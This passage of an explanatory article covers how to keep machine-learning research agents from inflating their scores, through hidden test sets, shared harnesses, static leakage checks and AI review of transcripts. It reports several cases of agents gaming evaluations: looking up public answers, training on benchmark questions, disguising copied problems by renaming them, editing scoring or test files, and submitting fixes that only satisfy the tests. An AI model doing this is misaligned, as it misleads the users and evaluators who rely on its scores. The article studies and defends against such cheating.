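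Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system without this protocol, so agents chose their own splits and reported their own scores. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile on 30 Kaggle competitions, where higher is better. Each figure has a standard error of about four points.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and the same for every candidate | 71.8 | 76.0 |
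| Chosen and reported by the agents | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The paper's text gives differences of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly smaller than those calculated from the table. Either way, the runs with self-reported scores gained nothing from two more days of work. This comparison supports the suspicion, raised by the financial-data runs, that bad measurement leads agents to build worse models as well as to overstate their performance.

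The comparison changed several things at once, but another result helps separate their effects. It made little difference whether the harness chose the final model by its score on the search set or on the unused 10%. The researchers therefore attribute most of the earlier damage to noise, such as lucky splits and scoring bugs, and little of it to overfitting through repeated use of the same rows. They expect overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

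Hiding the labels didn't make every high score valid. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. When the researchers read all the solution code by hand, they found problems in five of those 11. In the worst case, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the public dataset, extracted the answers and built a table matching them to the test questions. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. The harness had measured the predictions correctly, but the hidden labels were also available online. The phone company's records are presumably not online, but an agent with access to the company's database could look up the answers there.

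### Shared harnesses and separate test stages

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared harness to compare six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. Each run of the validation command uses one of 100 steps, and the agents see only validation results. At the end, the harness runs the code with the best validation score once on the test set. AIRA2's harness instead scores every candidate on the test data but hides those scores from both the agents and the search. Both arrangements are sound because test scores become inflated only when they are used to make a choice.

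Agents often save compute by testing candidates with shorter training or less data, which is another reason for a shared scorer. If each candidate has its own test, a score of 0.85 on one may mean less than 0.80 on another. At an ICML 2026 workshop, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues presented *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, which describes an external layer that scores all candidates under identical conditions. It starts with quick tests and makes them more thorough as the search narrows. In one 12-hour run on a competition about predicting pressure in a ventilator, the system's average error was 0.1354, better than all previous methods. A single run on one task can't show how much of that result came from the external scoring.

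Agentomics-ML builds classifiers from genetic data and is closer to something the phone company's user might run. According to BioGeMT's *Evaluation*, a page of the system's documentation, it evaluates a model in four stages:

- A dry run on a small sample confirms that the prediction script works.
- A validation score after each round decides whether to keep the new version.
- A training score serves only to detect overfitting.
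- A score on a hidden test set comes at the end of the run.

In the documentation's example, training accuracy is 98% and validation accuracy is 72%, and the system reports significant overfitting to the agent. The unrestricted tree, with 100% and about 78%, has a gap nearly as large.

The agent explores the data to decide whether a random split would be misleading, then makes its own split between training and validation data. It could get this wrong, and the hidden test set protects against that mistake. Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2025) say in *Agentomics-ML* that the software keeps the agent away from the test set throughout development and that many other systems don't. But the test stage runs only if the user supplies a separate test file, so someone who supplies a single table, as the phone company's user did, gets no test score.

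Even with the barrier in place, people can still select results by test score afterwards. Martinek and colleagues ran the system five times on each dataset and compared methods by their best test score, although they also published averages. With 200 test rows and five equally good, independent models, taking the best score would add about 3.4 points.

### Rules and a judge in PostTrainBench

Sometimes the evaluation data are public and the task requires internet access, so the pipeline can't hide the data from the agent. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small language model's score on a public benchmark. The agents could search the web freely and run the scoring script whenever they liked.

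Instead of isolation, the benchmark relied on written rules that banned training on its test questions or answers, editing the scoring script, and submitting any model the agent hadn't trained from the given starting model. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent had edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores. After each run, a second coding agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code and judged whether the first had broken the rules on data and models. A flagged run received the score of the untrained starting model.

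An audit of the more recent agents produced 23 flags for training on benchmark data, spread across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, received 12 flags in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Some violations were easy to spot, such as when MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times and wrote in a comment that the aim was to overfit. Others were harder to spot, such as when Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the benchmark and changed only the function names, adding "_custom" to them. Rank and colleagues warn that the judge may have missed violations in some runs and wrongly flagged others, so the true number could be higher or lower than 23.

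At least one kind of violation seems accidental. The public copy of a benchmark for calling software functions has a section named "train" that contains the evaluation data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it without identifying it as evaluation data. Whoever sets up a pipeline can prevent this by checking what each file contains before the agent starts.

The audit also shows why the minimal design returns only one score. Opus 4.6 looked up which numbered examples its model had failed and wrote new training data aimed at those failures. An agent can do this with a list of failed examples even if the list contains no answers.

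### Static analysis of the code

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, developed a version that looks for three faults: test rows used in training (overlap), processing of training and test data together (preprocessing leakage), and repeated use of the same test rows with no fresh ones for a final score (multi-test leakage). It works as follows:

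1. Trace how each table moves through the code, including copies and splits.
2. Mark operations that combine information from several rows, such as taking an average. Operations that treat each row separately can't leak information between rows.
3. Find the calls that fit and evaluate models, and link each model to its training and evaluation data.
4. Report overlap if the training and evaluation data come from the same rows, and preprocessing leakage if a combined value carries information from the evaluation rows into the training data.
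5. Treat data that the code evaluates repeatedly as validation data. If no model has any other test data, report multi-test leakage.

The phone company's script is easy to analyse because it passes `X` to both `fit` and `score`, which the tool's rules class as overlap. The tool doesn't flag a training score printed beside a held-out one, because it reports overlap only when all of a model's evaluation data overlap with its training data.

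The researchers compared the tool with careful manual labels on 100 public notebooks, documents that combine code and its results. It processed 94 of them, averaging about three seconds per notebook across the full collection. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct (97.6%), but it found only 40 of the 59 real faults (67.8%). Its overall accuracy was 92.9%, but a tool that never gave a warning would have scored 79%. The most common reason for a missed fault was a library the tool didn't support.

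The tool reported at least one of the three faults in 29.6% of about 108,000 notebooks from GitHub. Of all the models trained in these notebooks, 8.0% were evaluated only on data that overlapped with the training data.

AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, put this analysis into a plug-in for PyCharm, a Python editor. The plug-in highlights the faulty lines and offers a repair, such as moving the split above the step that chooses columns. They relied on the earlier accuracy figures and didn't measure the plug-in's own accuracy. They tried it on 31 files with eight volunteers, who were mostly very satisfied with it, including the repairs. One was less satisfied with the repairs because they only sketch a solution and leave a note for the programmer to finish it.

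*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that works in another popular editor and can send the fault to a language model to fix. It also relies on the original accuracy figures, and three students tested the tool. One of the repaired scripts printed in the paper would crash because it splits a table called `X` before creating it. An agent that applies these repairs automatically therefore has to rerun the code and check the result.

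Static analysis can't detect that a final-bill column reveals the label or that neighbouring days have nearly identical labels, because detecting either requires knowing what the data mean. It also checks only one file at a time. If an agent writes 100 scripts that each score the test set once, every script passes, even though the agent has used the test set 100 times. Only a record of all evaluations, the last step in the minimal design, would show the repeated use.

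### Transcript review at NIST

Code shows how an agent got a number but not what it told the user. A transcript contains both, along with the commands the agent ran and their output. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the US standards agency NIST and tests AI models for the government. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a tool that has language models read them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the process:

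1. Write a rubric of known ways to cheat on the task, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Give several reviewer models the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Have each reviewer name any violation, point to the relevant messages and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. Average the ratings, and report cases that reach 5 or more.

A rubric for the phone company might require reviewers to flag any message that presents a score on the model's training rows as accuracy on new customers, and to ignore scores that the agent clearly labels as training scores. Hidden scoring would give the user the correct accuracy, but only this kind of review would show that the agent had misreported it.

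Successful cheating was fairly rare in the evaluations CAISI reviewed, though failed attempts were much more common. On a benchmark of 498 real software faults, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly wouldn't have fixed the problem. The same model edited the test files in eight tasks but gained nothing, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. Human reviewers confirmed every successful case in these results but may have missed others.

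Getting useful reviews took several rounds of human work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, checking their findings by hand and then tightening the rubric. Reviewers were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms, because some old instructions had banned things the evaluators considered reasonable. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access. The most common legitimate use of the internet had been to install software, which a pipeline can do before the agent starts.

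### What the checks cost

Holding back 400 of 1,000 customers leaves the agent with 40% fewer rows to learn from. AIRA2 did better with hidden evaluation than without it, despite having 20% less training data, but it usually had far more than 1,000 rows. For a small table, it may be better to give the agent 800 labelled rows and have it submit training code instead of a finished model, so that the harness can run five-fold cross-validation itself. This removes the need for a separate validation set, but it is less secure because the agent has seen all 800 labels and could write them into its code. The 200 test rows therefore still have to stay hidden.

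Hiding a test set doesn't make it large or representative. The 81% in the example could still be off by five points in either direction. If the table contains a final-bill column, the hidden rows contain it too, and the service would appear to confirm a false score. Someone who knows the data still has to remove such columns and choose a suitable split.

The company most wants to know which current customers will cancel over the next year, but those labels don't exist yet. The pipeline can store the model's predictions now and score them when the year is over. This is the cleanest test available because no agent can leak an outcome that hasn't happened, but the result comes too late to guide the run. If a task will never have labels, a hidden scorer has nothing to compare the model's output with, so people have to inspect the work.

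Each new task also takes human time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had to prepare the extra splits for every competition, although they think an agent could do this. Their code audit and CAISI's review of flagged transcripts also needed people who understood the tasks.

### One user or a laboratory

| Check | A single user | A laboratory running many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows kept elsewhere and scored once | Always, with a short script | Always, through a separate service |
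| Limited or coarse validation scores | Worth it if the agent will try many models on few rows | Standard, with a log of every request |
| Static analysis | Useful if the agent uses a supported library | Automatic, on every script |
| Isolation from the internet and other runs | A separate folder and account, with no copy of the labels | Containers with software already installed |
| Transcript review | Read the final script and the agent's report | Several reviewer models, with people checking what they flag |

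A laboratory has more reason to isolate runs from each other, as the Quran study did after one agent had read another run's files. Laboratories also compare agents and publish the results, so an undetected violation can mislead many people. A transcript tool is worth the effort for a laboratory because it can be used on thousands of runs.

A single user can get most of the protection from the check in the first row. For the phone company, this means moving 200 random customers to a file on another computer before starting the agent, then using the user's own script to test the finished model on them. This takes a few minutes, and the user doesn't need to know how the agent built the model. If the agent reports 100% and the script prints 78%, the user should rely on the 78% score.
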